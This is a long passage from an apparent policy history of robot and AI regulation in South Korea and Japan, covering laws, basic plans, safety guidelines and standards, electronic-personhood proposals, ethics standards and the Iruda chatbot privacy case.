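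The additions belong to the half of Lee's plan that parliament had left out. A new Article 19-2 provides for a "damage liability business" for intelligent robots, which sounds close to Lee's mutual fund. Liability had long been a weak point, and *A Study on the Improvement of the Intelligent Robots Act* (2019) still found too little discussion of who is liable when robots cause accidents. In May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act*, parliament added safety certification and compulsory insurance for robots that work outdoors.

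### Four basic plans

The government has written a basic plan every five years, as Article 5 requires. Invest KOREA's *Global Trends in the Manufacturing Robotics Industry* describes how the plans changed.

Under the first plan (2009 to 2013) and the second (2014 to 2018), the government tried to create a market by placing robots in factories, schools and other settings. Public institutions led research projects worth 628.8 billion won over the two plans, or about 63 billion a year. Before the Act, the government had reportedly spent more on robot research, 80 billion a year. The two figures may not count the same projects, but if they are comparable, the Act did not increase research funding.

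The third plan (2019 to 2023) gave companies a larger role. The government developed standard ways of using robots and trained users, while companies were to distribute the robots through rental and leasing. This change was sensible because a small factory that can't risk buying a robot might well rent one for a year. If the robot turns out to be useless, the factory can return it, and the government doesn't count it as successfully distributed.

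The policy council approved the fourth plan (2024 to 2028) on 16 January 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Robot Parts Localization Rate Reaches 80%* lists its targets, most of them for 2030. Korea would have a million advanced robots in use and a robot industry worth more than 20 trillion won, up from 5.6 trillion in 2021. It would domestically produce 80% of key parts such as gear reducers and servomotors, up from 44%. The government and companies would together invest more than 3 trillion won, including about 200 billion for a national test field where developers can check that a robot is safe and reliable before selling it.

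The fourth plan also promised robot ethics guidelines, seventeen years after the draft charter, and a full revision of the Act. The government wanted the revision passed in 2024, but it had not passed by October 2025, when the Act still had its old chapters and gaps where parliament had deleted articles. In September 2026 Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's leader in parliament, introduced a separate special act for mobile robots. Edaily (2026) reported that it would cover everything from trials to safety management. Ju had recommended a separate act as one of two options in 2011.

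### Did it work?

The Act failed by the government's own targets. Korea was supposed to have a robot industry worth 30 trillion won by 2013, but in 2021 the industry was worth 5.6 trillion, less than a fifth of the target. In 2014 the government set a lower target of 7 trillion won by 2018. The industry still had not reached it in 2023, when sales were about 5.98 trillion, according to official survey figures in Jung's *산업용 로봇 시장의 미래 전망과 M&A*, a report for the accounting firm Samil PwC.

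The targets were unrealistic, but the industry's growth was respectable. Between 2008 and 2021, it grew roughly sixfold from about 896 billion won, or about 15% a year, although the 2021 figure may cover more kinds of product. Growth then slowed to about 3% a year between 2021 and 2023. To reach 20 trillion won in 2030, the industry would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year from 2023.

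It is also hard to tell how much of the growth came from the Act. Korea had 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, more than any other country and over six times the world average of 162. Invest KOREA attributes this to the electronics and car industries, which would have bought robots anyway to save money. Kwon Gu-bok's *로봇산업의 국내외 동향 및 전망*, a bank's research report, shows the same pattern in 2014, when robot output rose by 19.2% but most of it was manufacturing robots for the home market.

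Service robots, which work among people and had inspired the policy, remained the smaller part of the industry. *「2024~2028년 로봇산업 육성을 위한 청사진」 발표*, by the law firm Hwawoo, reports that manufacturing robots and parts made up 84% of the market in 2021 and describes the service robot market as being at an early stage. It also estimates that Korean sensor and software technology, on which service robots depend, was at about two-thirds of the level of countries such as Japan and Germany. This gap may partly explain why the market was small. By 2023 service robots had sales of about 1.05 trillion won, or 17.5% of the total, which is substantial but modest after fifteen years of planning.

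Robotland did worse. Incheon and the southern port of Masan took up the offer. The park in Masan opened in 2019, eleven years after the Act took effect. By then Incheon had built offices for robot companies, but no theme park. Even a successful park would have been a strange way to promote the industry, since people who enjoy robot shows don't necessarily want to buy robots.

The Act's less visible achievements were an agency with a permanent staff, yearly statistics and a plan that outlasted several governments. The statistics make it much easier to show that the plans missed their targets.

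They have not made officials more cautious. In June 2026 the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, announced that Korea would raise its share of the world market for humanoid robots from about 1% to 20%, and he wanted at least 30 specialised AI robot companies (Son Ji-hye, 2026, *김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표”*). The same month, a survey by the industry's association found that the firms that fit robots into each customer's production line made an average operating profit of only 200 to 300 million won a year (Kim Myung-hee, 2026, *'평균 영업이익 2억' 로봇 SI기업, 중요성 커지는데 현실은 '영세'*). These firms have little money to spare for collecting the data that AI-driven robots need.

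At a forum in parliament in October 2026, Hyundai Motor and the robot maker Rainbow Robotics warned that Chinese firms could take over the Korean market. According to Kim Myung-hee's report on the forum, *현대차·레인보우 “AI로봇 산업화, 공공수요·정부 리더십 중요”*, they asked for government leadership and public purchasing, much as the industry's lawyer had done in 2005.

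## Japan's robot zones, safety guidelines and national strategy, 2003 to 2015

Japan never passed a robot act like Korea's. Local police issued permits for robot tests on public roads under the ordinary traffic law, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wrote safety guidelines for makers, and Japanese engineers helped write an international standard for care robots. In February 2015 the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, a cabinet body, brought most of this work together in a five-year plan, the *New Robot Strategy*. Of these measures, only the permit requirement could legally stop anyone from using a robot.

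### Robots on the streets of Fukuoka

In the early 2000s, Japanese engineers could build walking robots but had trouble operating them in public. Engadget's *Robot's public defender* (2004) reports that local police had stopped several public robot displays over the years. The obstacle was the Road Traffic Act, which *Fukuoka's robot zone breeding ground for innovation* reports made no allowance for powered machines on the road other than cars and motorcycles.

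The one option the Act offered robot developers was a road-use permit, which anyone can request from the local police chief to use a road for something other than traffic, such as building work or a market stall. But the police had no rules for deciding applications involving robots, and an officer took no risk by refusing one.

Prime Minister Koizumi's government had recently created "special zones for structural reform". Under this scheme, a local authority asks the national government to relax a particular rule within its area, and the government can extend the change to the whole country if it causes no trouble. Fukuoka Prefecture and the cities of Fukuoka and Kitakyushu applied together, and the government approved their robot zone in November 2003, three months before the robot fair that produced the World Robot Declaration.

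The National Police Agency then issued special rules to make it easier to test robots on public roads. Researchers still needed a permit, but the police now had grounds for granting one. The first project sent a robot shopping in a busy part of Fukuoka. Researchers could also collect data on steps, street corners and crowds, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Regulators learned from the zone mainly that an ordinary permit was enough for robot experiments on public roads. In 2006 the police agency issued a procedure for granting such permits, apparently for the whole country, so experiments no longer depended on a zone. The tests were much weaker evidence about danger, because a few walks with engineers close by can show that a robot copes with a kerb but little about how it would behave alone among strangers every day for a year.

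### METI's safety guidelines of 2007

The permits covered experiments, but a company that wanted to sell a household robot also needed to know how safe it had to be. In its May 2006 final report, *ロボット政策研究会 報告書*, METI's Robot Policy Study Group recommended safety guidelines for "next-generation robots". It also wanted a centre to collect accident reports and more work on who would be liable under product liability law. The group assumed that a robot's risks are worth taking only if the robot is useful.

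METI had a draft ready by the following spring. According to *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), the draft defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is. Under the draft, a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers would then develop stricter measures.

The philosopher Kojiro Honda reproduces the main clauses of the final guidelines in *工学倫理とロボット倫理* (2013) ("Engineering Ethics and Robot Ethics"). Makers had to reduce risk in a fixed order:

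1. Design the danger out of the robot.
2. If the remaining risk is still too high, add guards and other protective measures.
3. If some risk remains even then, give sellers, managers and users the information they need to deal with it.

Under this order, a maker could not simply put a warning sticker on a sharp edge that it could have rounded off. Makers also had to check that protective measures didn't create new hazards. A soft cover, for example, might overheat the battery. They had to record the risk assessment and the measures they took in response, set up a system for responding quickly to accidents, and log every injury and serious safety fault.

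The guidelines were soft law, so METI could not fine a maker that ignored them. They probably had practical force because a company with no risk assessment on file would look careless in court after an accident, and a hospital could ask to see the assessment before buying a robot.

Korea published its draft ethics charter the same year, and Honda preferred the Korean approach because it covered makers, users and robots. METI's guidelines dealt with safety and left out the social effects of a robot's design and the attitudes of consumers, but the narrower document was more useful to an engineer. It resembles the "practical guidelines" that Korea's robot manufacturers were requesting at the time. Japan has also kept to guidance for robots with AI, most recently in the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide of July 2026.

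### A risk assessment for a robot suit

Yoshiyuki Sankai's group at the University of Tsukuba developed HAL, a robot suit that uses motors at the joints to add to the wearer's strength. Hospitals have used it in rehabilitation. Honda reports that the main hazard is overloading a joint, which could cause a fracture, dislocation, sprain, torn muscle or inflammation.

METI's definition of risk needs numbers before anyone can use it. Aichi Prefecture's risk-assessment sheet for robot trials provides a simple method. The assessor scores the severity of the harm from 1 (no injury or brief pain) to 4 (long treatment). Three further scores cover how long people are exposed, from 1 to 4, how likely the dangerous event is, from 1 to 4, and whether the person could avoid it, which is 3 if avoidance is impossible and 1 if it is possible under some conditions. The formula is:

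risk = severity × (exposure + likelihood + avoidance)

A risk total of 15 or more is unacceptable. A total of 7 to 14 is acceptable with conditions, though the maker should try to lower the risk, and a total of 3 to 6 requires no further action from the maker.

Suppose a motor in the suit bends a patient's knee too far. The scores below are illustrative. HAL has the first two safeguards, and the stop button is added for the example.

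| Stage | Severity | Exposure | Likelihood | Avoidance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| Motors too weak to exceed what a joint can bear, plus mechanical stops | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Monitoring of force, speed and angle, with limits on output | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Stop button in the patient's hand | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

METI put the design changes first because they reduce the risk most. Monitoring is of limited help because the patient is strapped into the machine throughout and can't step away. A factory worker would have a low exposure score and might be able to jump back. After the last stage, the maker would have to tell therapists about the remaining risk, for example by warning them not to use the suit on patients with brittle bones. It would then repeat the process for falls, battery fires and every other hazard it could think of.

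The risk score is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the judgment of the company that wants to sell the suit. If the company's assessor decides that the remaining injury is only brief pain, severity falls from 2 to 1 and the total from 12 to 6, and the company need not reduce the risk further. Outside standards limit this freedom somewhat, and HAL's designers drew on existing standards for medical equipment and artificial legs.

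### From Tsukuba to ISO 13482

Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues assessed seven service robots in *Consideration on safety for emerging technology*, when companies were already selling such machines ahead of worldwide guidelines. Work on a common standard had begun in 2006, when delegates at an international conference agreed to discuss safety rules for robots that support people in daily life. Without a common standard, each maker could choose its own numbers, which would make it hard for buyers to compare robots.

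Japan supported this work with public money and laboratories. Its technology agency NEDO ran a project to bring life-support robots into practical use, with final targets for fiscal 2013. The national research institute AIST developed robots and also worked on safety tests and international standards, according to its *Personal Care Robots*. A test centre in Tsukuba offered 18 kinds of test, including driving, durability, contact with people and electromagnetic interference.

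The result was ISO 13482, which took effect in February 2014 and covers personal care robots outside medicine. It has three main categories: mobile servants, such as robots that fetch things; physical assistants, such as the HAL suit; and machines that carry people. Makers have to identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce them, much as under METI's guidelines. By early 2015, four robots had gained certificates after testing at Tsukuba.

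The standard was voluntary in Japan but had legal weight in Europe. The EU recognised it under its Machinery Directive, so makers that followed it could much more easily get the CE mark, which machines need for sale there. However, European authorities might classify some care robots as medical devices, to which other rules apply. The *New Robot Strategy* therefore included talks with the EU on which robots should count as medical devices.

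The labour ministry used the same method in December 2013 when it relaxed the factory-fence rule, which had applied to industrial robots with an output above 80 watts. According to Hiroyasu Ikeda's 2015 slides on robots that work with people, a robot above that limit could now work beside people if a risk assessment showed no danger or if it met the international standard for industrial robots. Both routes required a technical file and a declaration of conformity. The old limit was a crude measure of danger, since a weak robot holding a knife can be more dangerous than a strong one holding a sponge. But an inspector could check it in a minute, while judging a technical file takes expertise.

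### The vacuum cleaner that Panasonic didn't sell

Japanese companies were slow to sell robot vacuums even though the American Roomba was on sale in Japan. Honda cites a 2012 newspaper report in which a Panasonic engineer insisted that the company had the technology but could not guarantee "100% safety". The company could face a large claim for damages if the robot bumped into a household Buddhist altar and knocked over a candle, starting a fire, or if it fell downstairs onto someone or tripped a toddler.

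Honda concluded that firms would keep holding back unless consumers accepted some risk, and wanted makers and the public to discuss how much. The engineer was also applying a test of 100% safety, which no vacuum cleaner can meet. METI's guidelines were far less strict, requiring makers only to reduce risk to a tolerable level, which is possible.

Fear of liability doesn't fully explain Panasonic's delay. Japanese product liability law treats an importer like a manufacturer, so whoever brought Roombas into Japan faced the same legal risk from candles on household altars. Panasonic may have had more to lose because it was a household name with many other products to protect. It may also have misjudged the market and found safety a more respectable explanation. It began selling its own robot vacuum in March 2015, although the liability law had not changed. Its care bed that turns into a wheelchair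 had already received an ISO 13482 certificate in 2014, so the company was willing to sell a robot that holds a frail person once there was a safety standard it could cite.

The government made little progress on liability. METI's study group asked for more work on it in 2006, and in 2015 the extent of manufacturers' responsibility was still listed as a matter to consider.

### The New Robot Strategy

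Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government adopted the strategy on 10 February 2015 partly because it thought Japan was losing its lead. Japanese firms still supplied about half the world's industrial robots by value in 2012, and over 90% of some key parts. But Japan's factories had only about 23% of the world's robots in use, down from 42% in 2004, although the 2004 figure used a broader count. China had overtaken Japan in new installations in 2013. Google had bought several robot companies, including a Japanese team that had come first in an American competition for rescue robots. Officials feared that Japan would become a "Galapagos", developing excellent machines in isolation that suited nobody outside the country.

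The strategy had three aims:

- **Innovation:** to make Japan the world's main centre for creating robots, by training specialists, funding research and matching makers with users.
- **Use:** to make Japan the leading society in using robots, including in small firms, care homes, farms and the repair of bridges.
- **Data and standards:** to lead in robots that connect to networks and collect data, and to write the international rules for them.

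Officials also broadened the meaning of "robot" in the strategy. Japan's industrial standard required a robot to have sensors, a control system and moving parts. They expected artificial intelligence and networks to make this definition obsolete, because a control system alone might do a robot's work through other devices. Cars, phones, household appliances and houses could then count as robots. Korea's statute, by contrast, still covered only mechanical devices. The wider definition brought Japanese robot policy close to AI policy, but it also made the robot market much harder to measure.

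A new body, the Robot Revolution Initiative, was to coordinate the work. Its members would include industry associations, universities, research institutes and local organisations. They would match users with makers who might solve their problems, plan international standards, examine data security, share good examples and propose regulatory reforms. The initiative could not license or punish anyone. Some of its tasks resembled those of Korea's robot institute, but it had no statutory basis.

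The strategy also included a robot project worth 100 billion yen. The Cabinet Secretariat's executive summary describes policies to "prime the pump" and attract private investment, so companies were to supply part of the money. Spread over five years, the total would be 20 billion yen a year.

The government's sales targets were far more ambitious. It wanted the market for robots in manufacturing to double from 600 billion yen to 1.2 trillion by 2020, and the market outside manufacturing to grow twentyfold, from 60 billion to 1.2 trillion, or about 82% a year for five years. The combined target of 2.4 trillion yen was still less than the 3 trillion that the robot industry's association had once forecast for 2010.

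The Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy* (2015) lists further targets for each sector. The domestic market for care robots would reach 50 billion yen, and the robots would eliminate the risk of back injury when carers lift people. Warehouses would use robots for about 30% of picking, sorting and checking, up from almost none. Robots and sensors would help maintain at least a fifth of important ageing infrastructure, and farms would use self-driving tractors. The government also wanted 80% of people to be willing to have a robot help care for them, up from about 65% in 2015.

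### What "robot barrier-free" meant

The Japanese government used the term "robot barrier-free society" for a society in which people and robots live and work together every day because no unnecessary barriers keep the robots out. It borrowed "barrier-free" from accessible design, where the term usually describes a building with ramps, lifts and wide doors for disabled people.

Robots were much worse than people at handling varied situations, and Japanese officials accepted that this might not change much in the medium term. Adapting the surroundings to suit robots could therefore be cheaper. If every warehouse used the standard pallet, 1,100 millimetres square, a robot would not have to recognise dozens of shapes. Korean officials had similarly considered removing door thresholds from homes.

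The comparison with disability is limited because a person in a wheelchair has a claim to enter the town hall and a robot does not. The benefit of a robot's access goes to whoever owns or uses it. Their interests sometimes coincide with other people's, since a floor without steps suits both a wheelchair and a delivery robot. They can also conflict, as when a traffic rule protects pedestrians by keeping heavy robots off the pavement.

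### The laws to be reformed

The government proposed a "well-balanced" reform that would remove some rules and write others. Its list covered several ministries.

| Area | Problem in 2015 | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Frequencies and power limits did not suit robots | New technical conditions by fiscal 2016, with frequencies shared with existing users |
| Medical devices | Slow review of new devices | Review within 14 months, or 10 for priority devices; 80% on time by fiscal 2018 |
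| Care insurance | Officials considered new equipment only once every three years | Requests accepted and decided at any time |
| Road traffic | Stand-on electric vehicles counted as cars or mopeds, and driverless tractors could not use public roads | New treatment considered after road trials and safety checks |
| Aviation | No clear rules for small drones | Study of whether to write them; rules for large drones to follow international standards |
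| Bridges and industrial plants | Rules assumed that a person would inspect by eye | Robots permitted where trials showed that they worked |
| Consumer safety | Product laws did not anticipate autonomous or remotely controlled robots | Accident analysis, then possible changes to technical standards and makers' responsibilities |

"Deregulation" describes only part of this. For roads and inspections, it meant loosening or reinterpreting rules made for people and ordinary vehicles. Stand-on vehicles, for instance, were already on trial in a special zone in Tsukuba. This was a harder case than Fukuoka because the machines had to meet vehicle standards as well as traffic rules. The government did not settle the question of robots on pavements until it changed traffic law in 2023.

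Radio was different because robots needed a new right to use spectrum. A drone that sends back live video may need frequencies that somebody else already uses, so removing the rules would have caused interference. The communications ministry therefore created a radio system for robots and drones in 2016.

American regulators cleared the da Vinci surgical robot in 2000, but Japan did not approve it until 2009, and Japanese hospitals could not buy it in the meantime. Review was only part of those nine years, since a maker must also run trials and decide to apply. The government's remedy for slow approval was to publish the criteria for judging new devices in advance and set deadlines for reviewers. It did not propose to lower the safety standard. In 2020 Japan approved its first domestically made surgical robot of this kind, Medicaroid's hinotori.

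For drones, the reform meant more regulation. In April 2015, two months after the government adopted the strategy, staff found a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office. Parliament amended the Aviation Act that September, and from December operators needed permission to fly over densely populated areas or near airports. The change also helped drone companies by making clear what they could do without permission. Political pressure from this chance incident settled the matter quickly, while the consumer-safety item, which had no such incident behind it, remained a plan to gather data and consider the issue.

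### The test field in Fukushima

The government chose the coast of Fukushima Prefecture, which the 2011 tsunami and nuclear accident had devastated, as the location of a national test site for land, water and aerial robots. The government also intended the site to help the region recover.

The *New Robot Strategy* lists four conditions for such a test site. The site needed enough space and freedom from existing rules, through the special-zone system. It had to serve public needs while attracting private customers. A stable body, such as a university or local government, had to run it. Test results also had to count towards something, such as a certificate, a public purchase or a change in the law. This last condition was the most important for regulation, because without it a company could pass every test in Fukushima and still be refused approval at home.

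The Fukushima Robot Test Field opened fully in 2020. Its English brochure, Fukushima Robot Test Field (2026), lists a 500-metre runway, a wind tunnel and Japan's largest test airspace for unmanned aircraft, where operators can practise forced landings and deliberate falls. A small company can afford to hire the netted airfield, which costs 55,600 yen for the whole or 20,200 yen for a third.

The Fukushima test field is almost the opposite of the Fukuoka zone, where robots were tested among real crowds and so had to be fairly safe already. In Fukushima, engineers can cut a drone's power to see what happens, without endangering bystanders. A robot that will work on a street needs both kinds of test, because passing in an empty field doesn't prove much about how it will behave in a crowd.

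### What Japan had reached by 2020

Japan missed its main factory target. The industry association put industrial robot production at about 770 billion yen in 2020, just under two-thirds of the 1.2 trillion the government wanted. The pandemic caused only part of the shortfall, because output had already peaked at about 910 billion yen in 2018. The number of robots in Japanese factories also grew slowly, rising only about 45% from 2012 to 2023.

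Care robots did much worse. Private estimates from around 2020 put annual sales at a few billion yen, against a target of 50 billion. The estimates differ in what they include, but sales fell far short under any reasonable definition. The government had identified one cause in 2015, when it warned that care homes could not afford the humanoids that Japanese laboratories liked to build. It funded cheaper, simpler devices and made insurance more flexible, but most homes still had no care robots.

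It is unclear how close the rest of the market outside manufacturing came to 1.2 trillion yen, because the total depends on whether drones, robot vacuums and self-driving tractors are counted. The strategy's own definition could also have included cars and phones, and with phones counted, Japan had already met the target before the strategy began.

The government did better with the items it controlled directly. It delivered the radio rules on time and built the test field. It also planned a "Robot Olympic" to coincide with the Tokyo Games. The preliminary event, by then called the World Robot Summit, took place in 2018, but the pandemic delayed the main event until 2021.

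## Korea turns from robots to AI, 2016 to 2020

In 2015, Japanese officials expected AI and networks to make the usual definition of a robot obsolete. South Korea reached a similar view in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo had no body, so a DeepMind employee placed its stones. The win shocked the country, but AlphaGo did not count as an intelligent robot under Korea's Robots Act, which covered only mechanical devices.

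### What AlphaGo changed

Two days after the last game, the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won on AI over five years. That was 200 billion won a year, about three times the yearly value of the public research projects under the first two robot plans.

The science ministry, then called the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, took the lead on AI. Its ICT side descended from the information ministry that had once predicted a robot in every home. The industry ministry remained responsible for the Robots Act and the robot industry. In December 2016 the government published a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society". Jang (2018), in a study for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, describes the plan as twelve tasks covering technology, industry and society.

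Kwon and Kim, of the steelmaker Posco's research institute, wrote in *지능형 로봇 활용, 어디까지 왔나?* (2017) that the centre of the robot market was also shifting from hardware to software firms as companies such as Google and Amazon entered it.

Some lawmakers tried to extend the Robots Act to AI. Park Jeong proposed adding software to the Act's definition of an intelligent robot. According to Jang, parliamentary staff saw this as an attempt to cover programs like AlphaGo. The staff objected that software can be part of a robot but is hardly a kind of robot. Parliament added only the software needed to run the robot. Jang thought that even if the Act now covered AI software, most of its provisions, such as those for robot theme parks, had little relevance to such software.

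The rest of Korean law was no better prepared. In October 2018 Jang found only six provisions that mentioned artificial intelligence, including one in an act to promote the game of Go.

### The Robot Basic Bill

In July 2017 Park Young-sun, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party, introduced a Robot Basic Bill. Its stated reason was that the Robots Act dealt only with the robot industry, while Korea needed a body to handle the problems that would arise as robots became common. The bill appears to have kept the Act's idea of a robot as something that perceives, judges and acts by itself, but extended it to cover software as well as machinery.

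The bill had five main parts:

- **Legal status:** the government would prepare policies to give robots the status of an "electronic person" with specific rights and duties, and to settle who pays for the harm they cause.
- **Ethics rules:** designers, makers and users would each have rules to follow.
- **A national committee:** it would deal with robot ethics and policy across the government.
- **Registration:** certain robots would go on a public register.
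- **Compensation:** the bill had provisions on damage caused by robots.

Hwang, a researcher at the Korea Consumer Agency, reviewed the bill in *로봇기본법제와 소비자 문제에 관한 연구* (2017) and treated compensation as the central issue for consumers. The hardest case was a robot that injures someone after learning a bad habit, perhaps from its owner. A product liability claim would fail because the robot had no defect when it left the factory.

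Electronic personhood was meant to help with such cases. The European Parliament (2017) explained the idea by comparing robots to companies, which are also legal persons and can be sued instead of their owners. The victim would likewise claim against the robot, without having to work out whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer was at fault.

However, a company can pay because it has assets, and a robot has none unless somebody provides them. If a care robot broke its patient's hip, making the robot an electronic person would give the patient a defendant but no money. The patient could collect if the law also required the maker or owner to pay into a fund or insure the robot, but the compensation would then come from the fund or insurer, and neither arrangement requires the robot to be a person. The maker might also pay its small contribution and then argue that the robot was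 liable instead when a large claim arrived.

### What came from Europe

The phrase "electronic person" almost certainly came from *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution the European Parliament adopted in February 2017, five months before Park's bill. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this status for the most advanced robots. Jang stressed that the European lawmakers meant the status to solve liability problems, not to recognise robots as holders of rights. Park's bill adopted the same status, but its wording about "rights and duties" made this limited purpose easy to miss.

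The other similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing because Korea had its own earlier versions. The European resolution included a register of advanced robots, but in 2005 the lawyer Lee Cheol had already proposed registering some Korean robots. The resolution also came with a code of conduct for engineers and model licences for designers and users, but Korea's 2007 draft charter already had separate chapters for makers and users. Even so, Park may well have found all of this in the European text.

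The Europeans had gone further than the Korean draft in one respect. They treated Asimov's laws as rules for robot designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. They also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" to record the logic behind their decisions. Korea's charter drafters once had a similar idea about tracing robots but apparently dropped it.

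South Korea and Japan also influenced Europe. The resolution mentions both among the countries already taking regulatory action on robots, and warns that Europe could have to follow standards set by others.

### Why the bill lapsed

Park's bill expired when parliament's term ended in May 2020, as all unfinished bills do. Jang had objected that a new basic act would overlap with existing laws, and that important questions such as liability needed more debate first. The experts Jang surveyed also preferred amending existing laws to passing a separate one. Park had less opportunity to push the bill after April 2019, when she became minister for small businesses.

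The Robots Act had also faced competition from a bill focused on software. In February 2017 Kang Hyo-sang introduced a basic bill for the intelligent information society, which had a more conventional liability rule. A user harmed by an AI service could claim against its provider, or against the seller if the AI was inside a product, and the provider would have to pay unless it proved it was not at fault. This would have helped the patient with the broken hip much more than giving the robot legal personality. Kang's bill also required a new committee to issue an ethics charter, which the Robots Act left optional.

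Parliament didn't pass Kang's bill as it stood either. It instead rewrote the existing law on information policy as the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which took effect on 10 December 2020.

No Korean law has adopted the idea of an electronic person, but the idea has not entirely disappeared. *Textile waste, rights for electronic person*, a 2024 newspaper column, describes a later bill that would give AI legal personality and allow a market for shares in electronic persons.

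### The second attempt at a robot charter

The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, the agency set up under the Robots Act, tried to revive the ethics charter in the same year. It announced that it would have a charter ready by 31 December 2017, according to You and Cho's *포스트휴먼 시대의 로봇과 인간의 윤리* (2018).

In *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (2017), the Software Policy & Research Institute blamed the failure of the 2007 project on officials, who ran it themselves, gave too little weight to experts, and failed to get engineers, social scientists and policymakers to work together. One of the project's goals was for Korea to propose a charter at an international engineering conference, which helps explain why the work was rushed.

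The deadline passed without a charter, and the researchers' 2019 proposal went no further. The second attempt probably failed more because of its timing than its drafting. By 2017 money and public interest had moved to AI, and a charter limited to robots would not have covered software such as AlphaGo.

The Software Policy & Research Institute had already drafted an alternative of about twenty articles, addressed to researchers, designers, makers, managers and users. It wanted guidelines without legal force because it thought binding rules were premature. It mainly argued that AI ethics, at the current level of technology, had to be ethics for people, but it left open the possibility that a much more advanced AI might one day have rights and duties of its own.

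### The AI ethics standards of December 2020

The science ministry took the same approach when it published national AI ethics standards on 23 December 2020. Its drafters had compared 25 sets of AI principles from Korea and abroad. The result has three principles:

1. **Human dignity:** AI must not harm people's lives or their physical or mental health.
2. **The public good:** AI should benefit society as a whole, including people who are easily left out.
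3. **Fitness for purpose:** AI is a tool for human life, and people should develop and use it accordingly.

Ten requirements follow, which apply from development to use: human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Most of these also appear in other countries' documents. Solidarity is less common and includes consideration for future generations.

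The ministry also settled the question that had stopped the robot charter in 2008. The standards assume an AI that is neither self-aware nor an independent person, so the drafters gave all duties to people and organisations.

| Matter | Who had the duty in the 2007 draft | Who has it in the 2020 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Not injuring people | The robot | People, who must not use AI to harm others |
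| Obeying humans | The robot | Developers and providers, who should let users control a system that makes a clear error |
| Being a friend and helper | The robot | Nobody |
| Protecting information | Manufacturers | Everyone who develops or uses AI |
| Recycling old machines | Manufacturers | Nobody |
| Not abusing the machine | Users | Nobody |
| Making clear who is responsible | Nobody | Designers, providers and users |

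The ban on injury and the duty to obey both survived in a form engineers can use. The new duty to make clear who is responsible addressed a gap in the 2007 draft, although it still didn't determine who would pay.

The 2020 standards no longer require users to treat the machine well. This follows from calling AI a tool, since people have no duty to respect tools. But the standards also drop the old rule against illegal modification, leaving only a general ban on harmful use.

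### Thirty tasks for the lawyers

The day after the ministry issued the standards, the government presented its *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap for reforming the law on AI. Forty legal and academic experts helped prepare it. The science ministry was responsible, alone or jointly, for 14 of its 30 tasks, while the industry ministry, which had run robot policy since 2007, shared responsibility for one.

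Officials classed 18 tasks as promoting AI and 12 as preventing harm. Even for the tasks meant to prevent harm, they preferred guidelines and self-regulation to binding rules, because they feared that direct regulation of algorithms would discourage companies from developing them. They also planned to teach AI ethics in schools from 2022, as the industry ministry had once planned to do with the robot charter.

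For the first half of 2021, the government planned a basic law on data, copyright changes to let companies train AI on protected works, and a right for people to demand an explanation of automated decisions. That right did not take effect until March 2024.

Officials put off all liability questions until 2023 or later, including compensation for harm, contracts made by AI, and whether AI could be a legal person. Yet the experts in Jang's 2018 survey had ranked liability for accidents as the most important and most urgent legal question about AI.

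The delay mattered more for software than for robots, because attention had moved to software and people injured by it had weaker protection. Korea's product liability law covers movable goods. Jang explains that a robot with AI inside clearly qualifies, but most scholars thought that software on its own did not. A patient can therefore at least try a product liability claim if a care robot gives them the wrong pills, but probably not if an app tells them to take the wrong pills.

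Postponing legal personality was easier to defend. The roadmap noted that the European proposal had never become law, and treated legal personality as a question for much stronger AI. The government would first clarify responsibility for AI as a tool. Officials also considered new sanctions aimed at the machine, such as dismantling, reprogramming or scrapping an AI involved in a crime. These work more like a recall than a punishment, since they take an asset from the owner but nothing the AI cares about.

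One task in the roadmap could have produced binding safety rules. Article 21 of the new informatization act required businesses to follow the science minister's technical standards for AI that closely affects people's lives or physical safety. The minister had not yet issued any, because officials thought the technology and the market were too immature. The roadmap scheduled the standards for late 2022 and suggested making emergency stops and activity logs compulsory.

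### Iruda

The new standards had their first public test the same week the ministry published them, when the Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old female student. About 750,000 people talked to it in its first three weeks. Some users swapped tips online on how to draw it into sexual conversations, and Iruda made insulting remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Then users noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses.

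Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to its other apps, including Science of Love, for an analysis of their relationships. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people without first removing names, phone numbers and addresses. Scatter Lab argued that its privacy policy mentioned "developing new services". The commission decided that users seeking relationship advice could not have expected that phrase to include a chatbot.

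The ethics standards covered this almost exactly, since their data management requirement was that nobody should use data for anything other than its intended purpose. But the standards gave the science ministry no power to demand Scatter Lab's files, order it to delete anything or fine it. The commission had such powers under the Personal Information Protection Act, and had become a full enforcement agency only in August 2020. In April 2021 it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won on the company, partly for collecting data from children under 14 without their parents' consent.

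The sum was small, about 170 won for each person whose messages the company had used. But other AI companies had to take the legal finding into account, and it helped establish that a vague line in a privacy policy does not permit a company to train AI on people's private conversations. In 2025 a Seoul court also ordered Scatter Lab to pay some of the users up to 400,000 won each in compensation.

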